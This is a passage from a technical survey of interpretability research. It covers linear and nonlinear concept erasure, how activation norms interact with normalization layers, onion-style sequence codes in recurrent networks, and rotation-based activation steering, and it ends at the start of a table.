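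Large steps make this more likely, which fits the incoherent text they produced in the K-Steering experiments. One remedy is to train a model to move edited activations back towards the natural range. Control tasks measure how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels, which addresses the separate question of how much the probe computes for itself. But a probe can pass a control task and still have a misleading gradient, because the task tests its predictions on natural activations, while the edit depends on how those predictions change when the activation moves.

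## Can kernel methods erase a concept that is encoded nonlinearly?

Concept erasure removes a concept's value from an activation so that it can't be recovered, whereas following a classifier's gradient changes the value to another one. Researchers use erasure to keep attributes such as gender out of decisions based on a language model's activations, and to see how a network behaves without a concept. A short calculation is enough to prevent linear classifiers from recovering the concept. Preventing nonlinear classifiers from doing so is much harder, and kernel methods were an early attempt to extend the linear solution to them.

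### Linear erasure and its guarantee

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict the concept and then removes the component of every activation $x$ along the classifier's weight vector $w$:

$$x' = x - \frac{w^{\top}x}{w^{\top}w}\,w$$

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, removes the direction it uses from the activations, and repeats until a new classifier does no better than chance. A later method, R-LACE, trains a classifier to lower its error while training a projection to raise that error.

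*LEACE* (2023) replaced the training with a formula. For a researcher who knows the concept label $z$ of each activation, it is

$$x' = x - \Sigma_{xz}\,\Sigma_{zz}^{+}\,(z - \mathbb{E}[z])$$

Here $\Sigma_{xz}$ is the covariance between activations and labels, $\Sigma_{zz}^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of the labels' covariance, and $\mathbb{E}[z]$ is the average label. If the concept has two values, the formula shifts each class so that its average activation equals the overall average. Another version is fitted once on labelled data and then also works on activations without labels.

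*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) explains that linear erasure requires equal class averages. If the class averages are equal, a linear classifier's average score is the same for every class, as in the XOR example of the first section. Under cross-entropy and other convex losses, a spread of scores never has a lower average loss than a single score at their average. Always giving a linear classifier's average score, regardless of the activation, therefore does at least as well as using the classifier itself.

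The guarantee covers only the loss, and only for linear classifiers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank examples of one class above those of another after the class averages match.

### Two classes on concentric circles

Suppose an activation has two coordinates and a concept has two values, "inner" and "outer". The inner activations are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and the outer ones are (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). Both classes average to (0, 0), so LEACE leaves all eight points where they are.

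A linear classifier trained on these eight points cannot get a lower loss than one that gives every point the same score. This guarantee applies only to the loss, since a hand-picked rule, "outer if the horizontal coordinate is above 1.5", classifies five of the eight correctly. But a classifier that computes $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ gets 1 for every inner point and 4 for every outer one, so it separates them perfectly.

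Removing a direction doesn't solve the problem either. Without the vertical coordinate, the inner points become 1, 0, −1 and 0, and the outer points become 2, 0, −2 and 0, so the points at 2 and −2 are still recognizably outer. A linear projection can erase the concept completely only by deleting both coordinates, and this also deletes the angle, which is unrelated to the concept.

### Moving the game into a kernel feature space

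Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, tried to erase nonlinear information by applying the linear method to a larger set of features. A kernel $\kappa(x, y)$ measures the similarity of two vectors and equals the dot product $\Phi(x)^{\top}\Phi(y)$ of longer feature vectors. For example, the kernel $(x^{\top}y)^2$ on the plane corresponds to

$$\Phi(x) = (x_1^2,\ \sqrt{2}\,x_1x_2,\ x_2^2)$$

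In this space the two circles are linearly separable, because the first and third features add up to 1 for inner points and 4 for outer ones. Other kernels correspond to far more features, and the Gaussian (RBF) kernel corresponds to infinitely many.

Their objective is a game between a classifier and a projection:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P}\ \sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell\big(y_n,\ \theta^{\top}P\,\tilde\Phi(x_n)\big)$$

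- $x_n$ is the $n$th of $N$ training vectors, and $y_n$ is its concept label.
- $\tilde\Phi(x_n)$ is an approximate version of its feature vector.
- $P$ is a projection that removes one direction from the feature space.
- $\theta$ holds the classifier's weights.
- $\ell$ is the loss, which is high when the classifier's prediction is wrong.

Training alternates between changing $\theta$ to lower the loss and changing $P$ to raise it. The average of two projections is usually not a projection, so the set of projections is not convex. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore also let $P$ be such an average during training, which makes this minimax problem easier to solve.

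The Nyström approximation makes the game practical to compute. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the removed direction and the classifier's weights can both be written as weighted sums of the training examples' feature vectors, so the exact game can be evaluated from kernel values alone. But one evaluation takes on the order of $N^4$ steps, about $3 \times 10^{15}$ for the 7,350 training words in their experiment. The Nyström method approximates the table of kernel values between all pairs of words with a simpler one built from $L$ = 1,024 landmarks. This gives each word a feature vector of 1,024 numbers, and the dot products of these vectors approximate the kernel. Computing these vectors takes on the order of $L^2N + L^3$ steps, or about 9 billion, and the game is then an ordinary linear one on the new vectors.

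### Getting back to an ordinary vector

The game produces an edited feature vector, but a later layer or a downstream classifier takes a vector in the original space. Finding an original-space vector whose features match the edited ones is the pre-image problem. It often has no exact solution, because most points in the feature space are not the features of any input.

The circles show why. The class averages in the feature space differ along the direction $(1, 0, 1)$, so the best projection removes it:

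| Activation | Class | Features | After the projection | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Inner | (1, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, −0.5) | 0.71 |
| (0, 1) | Inner | (0, 0, 1) | (−0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.71 |
| (2, 0) | Outer | (4, 0, 0) | (2, 0, −2) | 2.83 |
| (0, 2) | Outer | (0, 0, 4) | (−2, 0, 2) | 2.83 |

The four opposite points have the same features as these. Both classes now have an average of zero in the feature space, so a linear classifier fails there. But no activation has the features (0.5, 0, −0.5), because the third feature is a square and cannot be negative.

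Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small neural network $f$ to find the closest match, by minimizing this sum over the training vectors:

$$\big\|P\tilde\Phi(x) - \tilde\Phi(f(x))\big\|^2 + \big\|(I-P)\,\tilde\Phi(f(x))\big\|^2$$

The first term is small if the features of the new vector $f(x)$ match the edited features. The second is small if the new vector has only a small component along the removed direction.

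In the circle example, the sum is lowest when $f$ multiplies every activation by 0.58. This moves the inner points to a distance of 0.58 from the centre and the outer points to 1.15, so a classifier using the same kernel as the erasure can still separate them perfectly. The projection erased the concept in the feature space, but mapping the activations back to the original space made it recoverable again.

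The table also shows a weakness that would remain even if the pre-image step were exact. The edited features of the two classes have different lengths, 0.71 and 2.83, so the classes again lie on concentric circles, now in the larger feature space. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) argues more generally that erasing a concept linearly in a feature space protects only against classifiers that are linear in that space.

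### Erasing gender from word vectors

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on 300-dimensional GloVe word embeddings. They ranked words along the direction between the vectors for "he" and "she", labelled the 7,500 words at one end male and the 7,500 at the other end female, and kept 4,500 of these words for testing. Because the labels come from a direction, a linear classifier can recover them from the original vectors, and every classifier they tried was more than 99% accurate. Gender therefore has a linear code in these vectors, by this report's definition. The experiment tests whether an erasure method can remove every trace of gender, including the nonlinear ones.

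They ran the game with polynomial, RBF, Laplace, linear and sigmoid kernels, and with two mixtures of these, using several settings of most kernels. Inside the feature space the erasure worked, as a linear classifier there was 50.59% accurate, almost exactly the 50.58% it would get by always guessing the more common label. They then computed the pre-images and trained new classifiers on them. These are the accuracies in percent, averaged over settings:

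| Kernel used for erasure | Same kernel | RBF kernel, another setting | Linear classifier | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 59 | 96 | 55 | 97 |
| RBF | 69 | 96 | 59 | 97 |
| Laplace | 75 | 96 | 61 | 97 |
| Linear | 54 | 96 | 54 | 97 |
| Sigmoid | 49 | 93 | 65 | 97 |
| Equal mixture | 49 | 96 | 58 | 97 |
| Learned mixture | 69 | 96 | 57 | 97 |

The erasure protected reasonably well against a classifier with the same kernel and settings, though not always. With the RBF kernel, the classifier's accuracy was 49%, 68% or 89%, depending on how quickly similarity fell with distance, and with some polynomial kernels it exceeded 90%. The average error of the pre-image step was only 1.81%, but the concept occupies a single direction in the feature space, so a small error can be enough to keep it.

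Erasure gave almost no protection against other nonlinear classifiers. A neural network with one hidden layer recovered gender with 97% accuracy regardless of which kernel was used for erasure, and a polynomial classifier with different settings reached 98%. Nonlinear kernels protected no better against these classifiers than the linear kernel. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that their results contradict their hypothesis that gender could be exhaustively removed in the right feature space.

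The erasure did little harm to other information. The correlation between the vectors' similarities and human judgments of word similarity fell from 0.400 to between 0.387 and 0.396. In a separate test on BERT's representations of short biographies, erasing gender with an RBF kernel reduced the accuracy of predicting the person's profession from 76.9% to 74.2%. Such small effects are expected, though, because the method removed little of the concept, which could still be predicted with 97% accuracy.

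The edit also reduced gender stereotypes, measured by comparing how close male and female names are to words for scientific and artistic fields. The score fell from 1.56 to about 0.74 for every kernel, including the linear one. A concept can therefore become much weaker on one test while remaining almost fully readable on another.

### Making the activation independent of the concept

Protection against every classifier requires the erased activations to be statistically independent of the concept, meaning that their distribution is the same for every value of the concept. Several recent methods aim for this directly, without removing a direction in a feature space.

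In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) adjusted an ordinary linear projection until two classes were hard to tell apart. They compared the classes' full distributions with the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the distance between the classes' average feature vectors under a Gaussian kernel. This distance is zero only if the distributions are identical. Because the kernel is used only to measure the difference, the edited vector stays in the original space and there is no pre-image to find. They got the best results by first applying LEACE to remove strong linear signals.

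Keeping fewer dimensions in the projection erases more of the concept but preserves less of the other information. When the concept is encoded nonlinearly, the projection may have to delete many dimensions, as in the circle example. On tweets labelled by dialect, the method kept only 15 dimensions, yet a classifier could still recover the dialect with 57% accuracy, compared with 54% for two competing nonlinear methods. It also lost more information about the tweets' sentiment than those methods did.

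Akbari and colleagues let the eraser itself be nonlinear. Their method, Obliviator, trains a network to transform the activation while minimizing the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which they estimate from $n$ examples as

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{trace}(KHLH)$$

$K$ contains the kernel similarity of every pair of transformed activations, $L$ contains the similarity of their concept labels, and $H$ subtracts the averages. The value is high if examples with the same label tend to have similar activations. With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, it is zero only if activation and concept are independent. Kernelized erasure removes a direction once from a fixed set of features, whereas Obliviator changes the activation until no smooth function of the result is correlated with the concept.

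Obliviator's objective also includes a term that rewards keeping other information, and the method works in many small rounds to preserve more of it. On BERT activations from three datasets, it reduced the accuracy of the best of several nonlinear classifiers to about chance. The best earlier methods left accuracy 8 to 12 percentage points above chance.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, found a simpler way to preserve the remaining information. They train an encoder $e$ that produces the erased representation $z = e(x)$, and a decoder $d$ that reconstructs the activation from $z$ and the concept label $c$. The loss is

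$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|x_i - d(e(x_i), c_i)\big\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z, C)$$

The decoder receives the label separately, so the encoder can discard the concept without making the reconstruction worse, but everything else has to pass through $z$. On the circles, the ideal encoder keeps the angle and drops the distance from the centre, and the decoder recovers the point from the angle and the class.

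The following accuracies, in percent, are for BERT's representations of biographies. The aim is to erase gender and keep profession. Always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5%. Saillenfest and Lemberger measured the first four rows, and Simai and colleagues measured the last three with their own classifiers, so small differences between the two sets of rows mean little.

| Method | Gender | Profession |
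|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| FaRM (2022) | 58.8 | 55.6 |
| KRaM (2023) | 56.4 | 51.4 |
| LEACE, then density matching, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| Obliviator | about 56 | about 56 |
| Obliviator, trained with profession labels | about 56 | about 61 |
| Encoder and decoder | about 56 | about 74 |

FaRM and KRaM train a network to spread out the representations within each class. The encoder and decoder clearly preserve the most, although they are trained without profession labels. Simai and colleagues report similar advantages on GPT-2, DeepSeek and Llama activations.

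### How much can survive a perfect erasure?

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* gives an upper bound. If the erased representation $Z$ contains no information about the concept $A$, then the information it retains about the original activation $X$ satisfies

$$I(Z; X) \le H(X \mid A)$$

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the activation that remains once the concept is known. If the eight points on the circles are equally likely, identifying one takes 3 bits. The class accounts for 1 bit, so an erased representation can keep at most 2. Keeping only the angle reaches this bound, because the angle has four equally likely values, or 2 bits. The linear projection that deletes both coordinates keeps no information.

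Simai and colleagues prove that their method reaches the same bound if the reconstruction is perfect, $z$ is exactly independent of the concept, and the rest of the information is independent of the concept to begin with, as the angle is. Training on limited data may not achieve perfect reconstruction or exact independence, and a low HSIC estimate doesn't prove independence.

The assumption of independence matters for real data. Suppose 30% of the women in a dataset and 10% of the men are nurses. A classifier that uses a representation independent of gender must label the same share of both groups as nurses, so its error rates for the two groups add up to at least 20 percentage points. Akbari and colleagues found that erasing gender from DeepSeek activations reduced profession accuracy only mildly when the method had profession labels. They suggested that the trade-off between erasure and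 accuracy reflects what a model has learned and "not necessarily an inherent real-world link". The model does seem to matter, since accuracy fell more for BERT, but a correlation in the data sets a minimum error for any model and erasure method.

### Does the network stop using a concept that classifiers cannot read?

In nearly all of these experiments, the network did not run on the erased activations. GloVe vectors have no later layers, and the experiments on BERT trained new classifiers on its output. This is the right test for someone who wants to keep gender out of a hiring system, but it does not show whether the original network used the concept, or in what form.

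Amnesic probing tests whether a network uses a property by erasing it from an activation, running the rest of the network, and measuring how performance changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that imperfect erasure undermines the conclusions one can draw. In the circles example, suppose the later layers compute $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and depend heavily on whether a point is inner or outer. Linear erasure changes nothing, so the output stays the same, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network ignores the concept. Kernel erasure has the same problem whenever later layers use the concept through functions that the chosen kernel did not cover. Even if a trained classifier cannot recover the concept after erasure, the layers of a transformer may still do so, because they are nonlinear functions of a different kind.

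The opposite mistake is to conclude from a change in output that the network needed the concept, when the erasure damaged something else. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) uses two controls for this. The first compares the damage from erasure with the damage from removing random directions. In two of three cases, random removal hurt performance more than INLP did, so INLP's effect was not specific to the property it removed. This did not happen with LEACE or with mean projection, a similar method based on the class averages. The second control gives the network the correct value of the property as an explicit input after erasure. If the erasure removed only that property, performance should recover, and it recovered better after LEACE or mean projection than after INLP.

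Even a perfect erasure tests only what happens without the concept, not what the network does with a particular value. Erasure can also move activations off the manifold. Moving all eight points on the circles to a distance of 1.5 erases the class, but the network never produces an activation there. A more informative test changes the distance from 1 to 2, keeps the angle, and checks whether the output becomes the one for the outer class. This is an interchange intervention on the class, and it requires a representation that separates the class from everything else.

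The encoder and decoder of Simai and colleagues provide one, since the decoder can receive a different label $c'$ from the original. They used this to make Qwen2.5 7B less toxic, by adding the difference between two decoded activations:

$$h' = h + \beta\,\big[d(e(h), c') - d(e(h), c)\big]$$

With $\beta = 1$, the nonlinear edit reduced the average toxicity of the model's text from 0.163 to 0.074, compared with 0.076 for adding a fixed vector and 0.078 for a linear map that matches the classes' averages and covariances. All three kept the text about equally close to the topic of the prompt. The nonlinear edit produced slightly more fluent text than the other two, but its advantage in toxicity was tiny.

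The experiment also provides little evidence about how the network encodes toxicity. Simai and colleagues edited the final activation, which the model turns into word probabilities with a single linear map, so no nonlinear layer processed the edited activation directly. Editing an earlier layer would test whether the rest of the network responds to toxicity in the form that the autoencoder learned.

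## Does the length of an activation vector carry information the network uses?

In the concentric circles of the previous section, the class of an activation depended only on its distance from the centre. That distance is the length of the vector, or its norm. Any activation $h$ is the product of its norm and a direction $\hat h$ of length 1:

$$h = \|h\|\,\hat h, \qquad \|h\| = \sqrt{h_1^2 + \dots + h_d^2}$$

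Adding a steering vector usually changes both the length and the direction of an activation. How much the change in length matters depends on what later layers do with it, and in most language models every layer begins by normalizing its input, which removes that change.

### What normalization removes and what survives

Before an attention or feed-forward layer processes an activation, a normalization step rescales it. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, give the formula for RMSNorm, the version in Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2:

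$$\mathrm{Norm}(h) = g \odot \frac{h}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2}$$

The learned vector $g$ is the same for every input. Doubling $h$ also doubles $\mathrm{RMS}(h)$, so the result stays the same. The older LayerNorm, which the Pythia models use, first subtracts the average of the $d$ numbers and then divides by their standard deviation, so it removes the norm too. (Both versions add a tiny constant to the denominator, which hardly matters here.)

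Normalization divides the whole activation by one number, so a layer cannot detect the activation's norm but can still detect the size of one component relative to the others. In the months example, the midpoint between January and May was half as long as any month, measured in the plane of the circle. If that plane holds only a small part of the activation's length, normalization leaves the midpoint's component in the plane about half as long as it should be relative to the rest of the activation.

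The norm of the whole activation also seems to carry little information about the concepts people usually steer. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained linear probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on normalized activations were about as accurate as probes trained on the original activations, and probes given only the norm performed near chance.

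### Why doubling an activation still changes the output

A layer processes a normalized copy of the activation, but it adds its result to the original, which keeps its length. If $L$ is an attention or feed-forward layer, the residual stream after it is

$$h_{\text{next}} = h + L(\mathrm{Norm}(h))$$

Let $u$ be the update that the layer adds. If a researcher doubles $h$, the normalized copy is the same, so $u$ is the same, and the sum becomes

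$$2h + u = 2\left(h + \tfrac{1}{2}u\right)$$

The next normalization removes the factor of 2 in front. The model therefore continues as if the layer had added only half its update.

For example, if $h = (3, 4)$ and $u = (2, -1)$, the ordinary sum $h + u$ is $(5, 3)$, and the sum after doubling the activation, $2h + u$, is $(8, 7)$. The original activation points 53 degrees above the horizontal axis. The update turns it to 31 degrees in the ordinary run but only to 41 degrees in the doubled one. The next layer then receives a different input in each run, so later updates differ too.

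Multiplying an activation by $c$ divides the relative weight of the next update by $c$, so later layers turn a long activation less than a short one. This effect is absent after the last block, where these models normalize once more before computing word probabilities, so doubling the activation there doesn't change the probabilities.

The calculation assumes that normalization comes before each layer, as in Llama, Qwen and Pythia. Gemma 2 also normalizes each layer's output before adding it, which does not affect the argument. In the original transformer design and in BERT, normalization comes after the addition, so a layer would receive the doubled activation at its full length and could compute a different update.

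### Storing a sequence at different scales

The clearest case of a network that uses an activation's magnitude to store information comes from recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time and keep everything they need in a single activation. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained gated recurrent unit (GRU) networks to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens from a vocabulary of 30. After the last token, the activation had to hold the entire sequence. The network then wrote the sequence out, receiving each token it produced as its next input. The networks' activations had between 48 and 1,024 numbers. The smallest network repeated 95% of new sequences perfectly, and those with 128 numbers or more repeated all of them.

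Csordás and colleagues tested whether each position has its own subspace, using a version of DAS that also learned which rotated coordinates belong to which position. The method succeeded on the largest networks and failed completely on the smallest. Using subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens worked on the medium-sized networks but still failed on the two smallest.

The networks' gates suggested another explanation. A GRU updates its activation by

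$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t$$

where $u_t$ depends on the new token and the previous activation, and the gate $z_t$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each number in the activation. In the largest network, the gates closed sharply and at different times, which reserves different numbers for different positions. In a small network, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each token entered the activation at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues call the result an onion representation, because the network recovers the sequence by peeling off one layer at a time.

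Suppose there are two tokens, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and each position has 0.4 times the scale of the previous one. The sequence A, B, B is then stored as

$$(1, 0) + 0.4\,(0, 1) + 0.16\,(0, 1) = (1,\ 0.56)$$

The first coordinate is the largest, so the network outputs A. Subtracting A leaves (0, 0.56), so the next output is B. Subtracting 0.4 times B leaves (0, 0.16), which gives B again. The factor has to be below 0.5 so that all the later tokens together contribute less than the current one. Csordás and colleagues built a small model that works this way, with a factor of 0.4, and all five versions they trained solved the task perfectly.

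Position here depends on the size of a component, not on the norm of the whole activation. Dividing (1, 0.56) by its norm preserves the ratio between its components, so normalization would not by itself prevent a transformer from using such a code.

### Why linear swaps fail and the onion intervention works

If the base sequence is A, B, B and the source is B, A, A, stored as (0.56, 1), swapping only the first token should produce B, B, B, stored as (0, 1.56). Swapping along any single direction gives a point on the circle whose diameter joins the base and the source, as in the HyperDAS example. That circle has a radius of 0.31, and (0, 1.56) is 1.10 from its centre, so no such swap can produce it. Swapping both coordinates copies the whole source sequence. No subspace holds the first token alone, because every position uses the same directions.

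The onion intervention adds the difference between the new token and the old one, scaled for the position. In the example, the scale of the first position is 1, so the edit adds B − A = (−1, 1) and gives exactly (0, 1.56). In a trained network the scales and token vectors are unknown, and Csordás and colleagues learned them by gradient descent:

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (E[\text{new}] - E[\text{old}]), \qquad s_j = g\gamma^{j} + \beta j + b$$

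Here $j$ is the position, $E$ holds one learned vector for each token, and $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ are learned vectors with one value for each number in the activation. The term with $\gamma$ makes the scale shrink exponentially. The following figures are the percentage of edits after which the network produced the intended sequence, averaged over five runs:

| Numbers in the activation | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
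|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap one subspace per position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Swap one subspace per pair of tokens | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion intervention | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

Two controls support the conclusion about the small networks. When Csordás and colleagues removed the exponential term, accuracy fell to 21%. They also trained networks that did not receive their own outputs during repetition and so could not peel. When these networks had hidden states of 64 numbers, the pairwise linear swap reached 95% accuracy, so the method can find subspaces in a network this small when they exist.

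A high score for the onion intervention doesn't establish an onion code by itself, though. The intervention also reached 94% on the largest networks (right-hand side of the table), where each position does have its own subspace. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the learned scales can differ between elements of the activation vector and so roughly imitate gates that close at different times. In the small networks, the argument for an onion code therefore also depends on the failed linear swaps and the pattern of the gates.

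Expressivity does not explain the difference between the methods. The onion intervention has 34 learned parameters per activation dimension, or 2,176 in a network of size 64, while a rotation matrix of that size has 4,096 entries. But the onion intervention's task is easier in two ways. It changes one token at a time, whereas the test with one subspace per position replaced about half the sequence. It also takes the old token's identity from the input instead of having to decode it from the activation.

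That second advantage matters because finding the token at a position is nonlinear, while changing it once it is known only requires adding a vector. On networks of size 64, a linear probe recovered the whole sequence 1% of the time and an ordinary nonlinear probe 4%. A probe that repeatedly identified the largest token and subtracted it recovered the sequence 97% of the time. An interchange intervention on an onion code would use this peeling to find the tokens in both the base and the source. Csordás and colleagues show that, if the peeling is exact, the intervention reduces to the same vector addition, so the source activation contributes only the identity of its token.

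An onion code let the small networks store sequences using fewer directions. Thirty tokens at nine positions make 270 combinations, far more than a 64-dimensional vector can hold in separate directions, but an onion code needs only 30 directions. Large language models also have many more features than dimensions, and Csordás and colleagues think this might create a similar pressure, but they did not test transformers. A network can also read the contents of an onion code only in a fixed order, which suits repeating a sequence better than most tasks.

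### Turning and stretching by the same distance

In transformers, researchers have studied the norm mostly by disturbing it. The difficulty is to compare a change of norm fairly with a change of direction, since either can be large or small. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, required both to move the activation by the same Euclidean distance $\delta$. To change the norm, they multiplied the activation by

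$$\alpha = 1 \pm \frac{\delta}{\|h\|}$$

with a random sign. To change the direction, they rotated it towards a random perpendicular direction by the angle

$$\theta = \arccos\left(1 - \frac{\delta^2}{2\|h\|^2}\right)$$

For an activation of norm 20 and $\delta = 5$, the first edit makes the activation 25% longer or shorter, and the second turns it by 14 degrees.

They applied these edits at every token position in layers 8 to 15 of the 24-layer Pythia-410M. They measured the model's loss on 281 Wikipedia sentences and its subject–verb agreement on 200 pairs of sentences. Loss is high when the model gives low probability to the actual next word. The agreement test checks whether the model gives the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability, such as "The dogs run" over "The dogs runs". Without any edit, the loss was 4.11 and agreement accuracy was 89.5%.

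| Distance $\delta$ | Rise in loss, norm changed | Rise in loss, direction changed | Agreement, norm changed | Agreement, direction changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | 3.76 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.26 | 7.06 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 4.60 | 7.72 | 53.5% | 67.4% |

Rotating the activation raised the loss more than changing its norm did, but changing the norm hurt agreement more. The gap in loss was proportionally largest at $\delta = 1$, where changing the norm raised the loss by 0.009 and rotation raised it by 0.368, more than 40 times as much. Vardhan and Teja conclude that direction and norm have partly distinct roles, with direction guiding which tokens attend to which and the norm controlling how strongly the model processes information about sentence structure.

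Rotation may have harmed the processing of grammar more than the agreement scores in the table suggest. After a rotation with $\delta = 10$, the model still got 77% of the agreement pairs right, even though its loss was about 11.2, which is worse than giving all of Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens equal probability (10.8). The test compares the probabilities of two nearly identical sentences, so damage that lowers both equally does not change the score.

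To find out how the damage reaches the output, Vardhan and Teja ran the model without an edit, stored the outputs of the normalization layers in layers 8 to 15, and inserted them into the run with the edit. With $\delta = 5$, this recovered 29.9% of the extra loss from changing the norm and 13.7% of the extra loss from changing the direction. Restoring the outputs of the attention layers recovered less of the extra loss from changing the norm (15.2%) and more of the extra loss from changing the direction (28.4%).

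The results of the normalization repair fit the doubling example. If attention and feed-forward layers receive clean normalized inputs, they add the same updates as in the clean run, but those updates are too small relative to a stretched activation and too large relative to a shrunken one. Roughly 70% of the damage from the norm survived the repair, so most of it probably came from this mismatch in size and not from layers computing the wrong updates. Vardhan and Teja attribute the surviving damage to feed-forward layers and residual connections, but the repair also restored the inputs to the feed-forward layers in the edited blocks.

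Their evidence for a link between norm and grammar is weaker. A word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree correlated with the norm of its activation at 0.14, so depth accounted for about 2% of the variation in norm. The correlation fell to 0.04 after the norm edits and only to 0.13 after the rotations, but random changes to the norm would weaken any correlation with it. A probe given only the norm identified a word's part of speech 29.7% of the time, compared with 81.6% for a probe given only the direction and 16.7% for chance.

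### What equal distance does not equalize

Matching the distance rules out the possibility that one kind of edit was simply bigger, but the edits still don't change the next layer's input equally. Normalization completely removes a change of norm before the next layer processes the activation, while a change of direction gets through in full. Much of the difference in loss at small distances therefore follows from the architecture. The drop in agreement is more informative because it shows that a change can affect the output even when normalization removes it from the next layer's input.

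Edits of equal distance can also differ in how unnatural they are. Norms in the edited layers of Pythia-410M typically range from 15 to 25, so changing a norm of 20 by 5 gives a value that natural inputs also produce. A random rotation moves the activation in a random direction within the 1,023 dimensions perpendicular to it. Most of these directions probably don't correspond to anything the model encodes, so the rotated activation is more likely to be off-manifold. A fairer comparison might rotate the activation towards another natural one, or scale each edit by how much natural activations vary in its direction.

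The match also holds only where the edit is made. With $\delta = 5$, the rotated activations were on average 123.8 away from their clean values by the final layer, and the rescaled ones 38.9. Vardhan and Teja acknowledge this and treat the difference in growth as part of the finding.

The results also vary between models. In Pythia-1.4B, changing the direction again did far more damage to the loss than changing the norm, and attention repair again recovered more of the damage from direction changes. In OPT-1.3B, which also uses LayerNorm, the loss result was similar, but attention repair recovered more of the damage from norm changes. In TinyLlama, which uses RMSNorm, changing the norm did about five times more damage to the loss than changing the direction at small distances. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalization explains the difference, but both types cancel the norm in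 the same way, and TinyLlama differs from Pythia in other respects too. The same $\delta$ can also be a much larger share of the norm in one model than in another.

### Steering by rotation

If concepts depend on direction, a researcher can steer by rotating the activation without changing its length. This avoids a problem with adding vectors. Vu and Nguyen note that activation norms grow from layer to layer, so a steering strength that suits one layer can be far too weak or too strong in another.

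Start with an activation $x$ of norm $r$ and a unit vector $s$ for the concept. The alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between them, and $v$ is the unit vector for the part of $x$ that is perpendicular to $s$. To give the activation a new alignment $\gamma$ and keep its norm, spherical steering computes

$$y = r\left(\gamma\, s + \sqrt{1 - \gamma^2}\; v\right)$$

For example, let $s = (1, 0)$ and $x = (3, 4)$. Then $r = 5$, $c = 0.6$ and $v = (0, 1)$. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the result is (4, 3), which still has norm 5. Adding a multiple of $s$ to $x$ to reach the same alignment gives (5.33, 4), which points in the same direction but has norm 6.67. The next layer would add the same update to both, and that update would be larger relative to the rotated vector, which is shorter.

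*Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) rotates activations in this way along a geodesic, which on a sphere is an arc. According to *Steering Geometry* (2026), the method first compares the activation with the target direction and the opposite direction, and rotates it only if it is close enough to the opposite direction.

Angular steering, the method of Vu and Nguyen, uses the same plane for every activation. The plane contains the concept direction $b_1$ and a second perpendicular direction $b_2$. If $P$ is the part of $h$ that lies in this plane, the edit turns that part to an angle $\theta$ from the concept direction and leaves everything else alone:

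$$h' = h - P + \|P\|\,(\cos\theta\; b_1 + \sin\theta\; b_2)$$

Setting $\theta$ to 90 degrees removes the activation's component along the concept direction, as linear erasure does, and smaller angles strengthen that component. Spherical steering instead rotates the whole activation in a plane that depends on the activation.

Householder pseudo-rotation, from Pham and Nguyen (2024), in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, decides separately for each activation whether to turn it and by how much. A linear probe separates wanted from unwanted activations. If the probe classifies an activation $a$ as unwanted, the method reflects it across the probe's boundary to get $\dot a$, using the Householder transformation described for HyperDAS. A small neural network then predicts an angle $\psi$, and the method rotates $a$ by that angle towards $\dot a$:

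$$a' = \frac{1}{\sin\omega}\Big[\sin(\omega - \psi)\,a + \sin(\psi)\,\dot a\Big]$$

Here $\omega$ is the angle between $a$ and $\dot a$. Suppose the probe's boundary is the vertical axis and $a = (-3, 4)$. The reflection is $(3, 4)$, which is 74 degrees from $a$. If the network predicts 90 degrees, the rotated vector is $(4, 3)$, slightly beyond the reflection and still of norm 5.

### Does keeping the norm protect the quality of the text?

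Pham and Nguyen compared their method with inference-time intervention (ITI), which adds fixed vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads. They measured accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, and perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

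| Model | Method | TruthfulQA accuracy | Perplexity |
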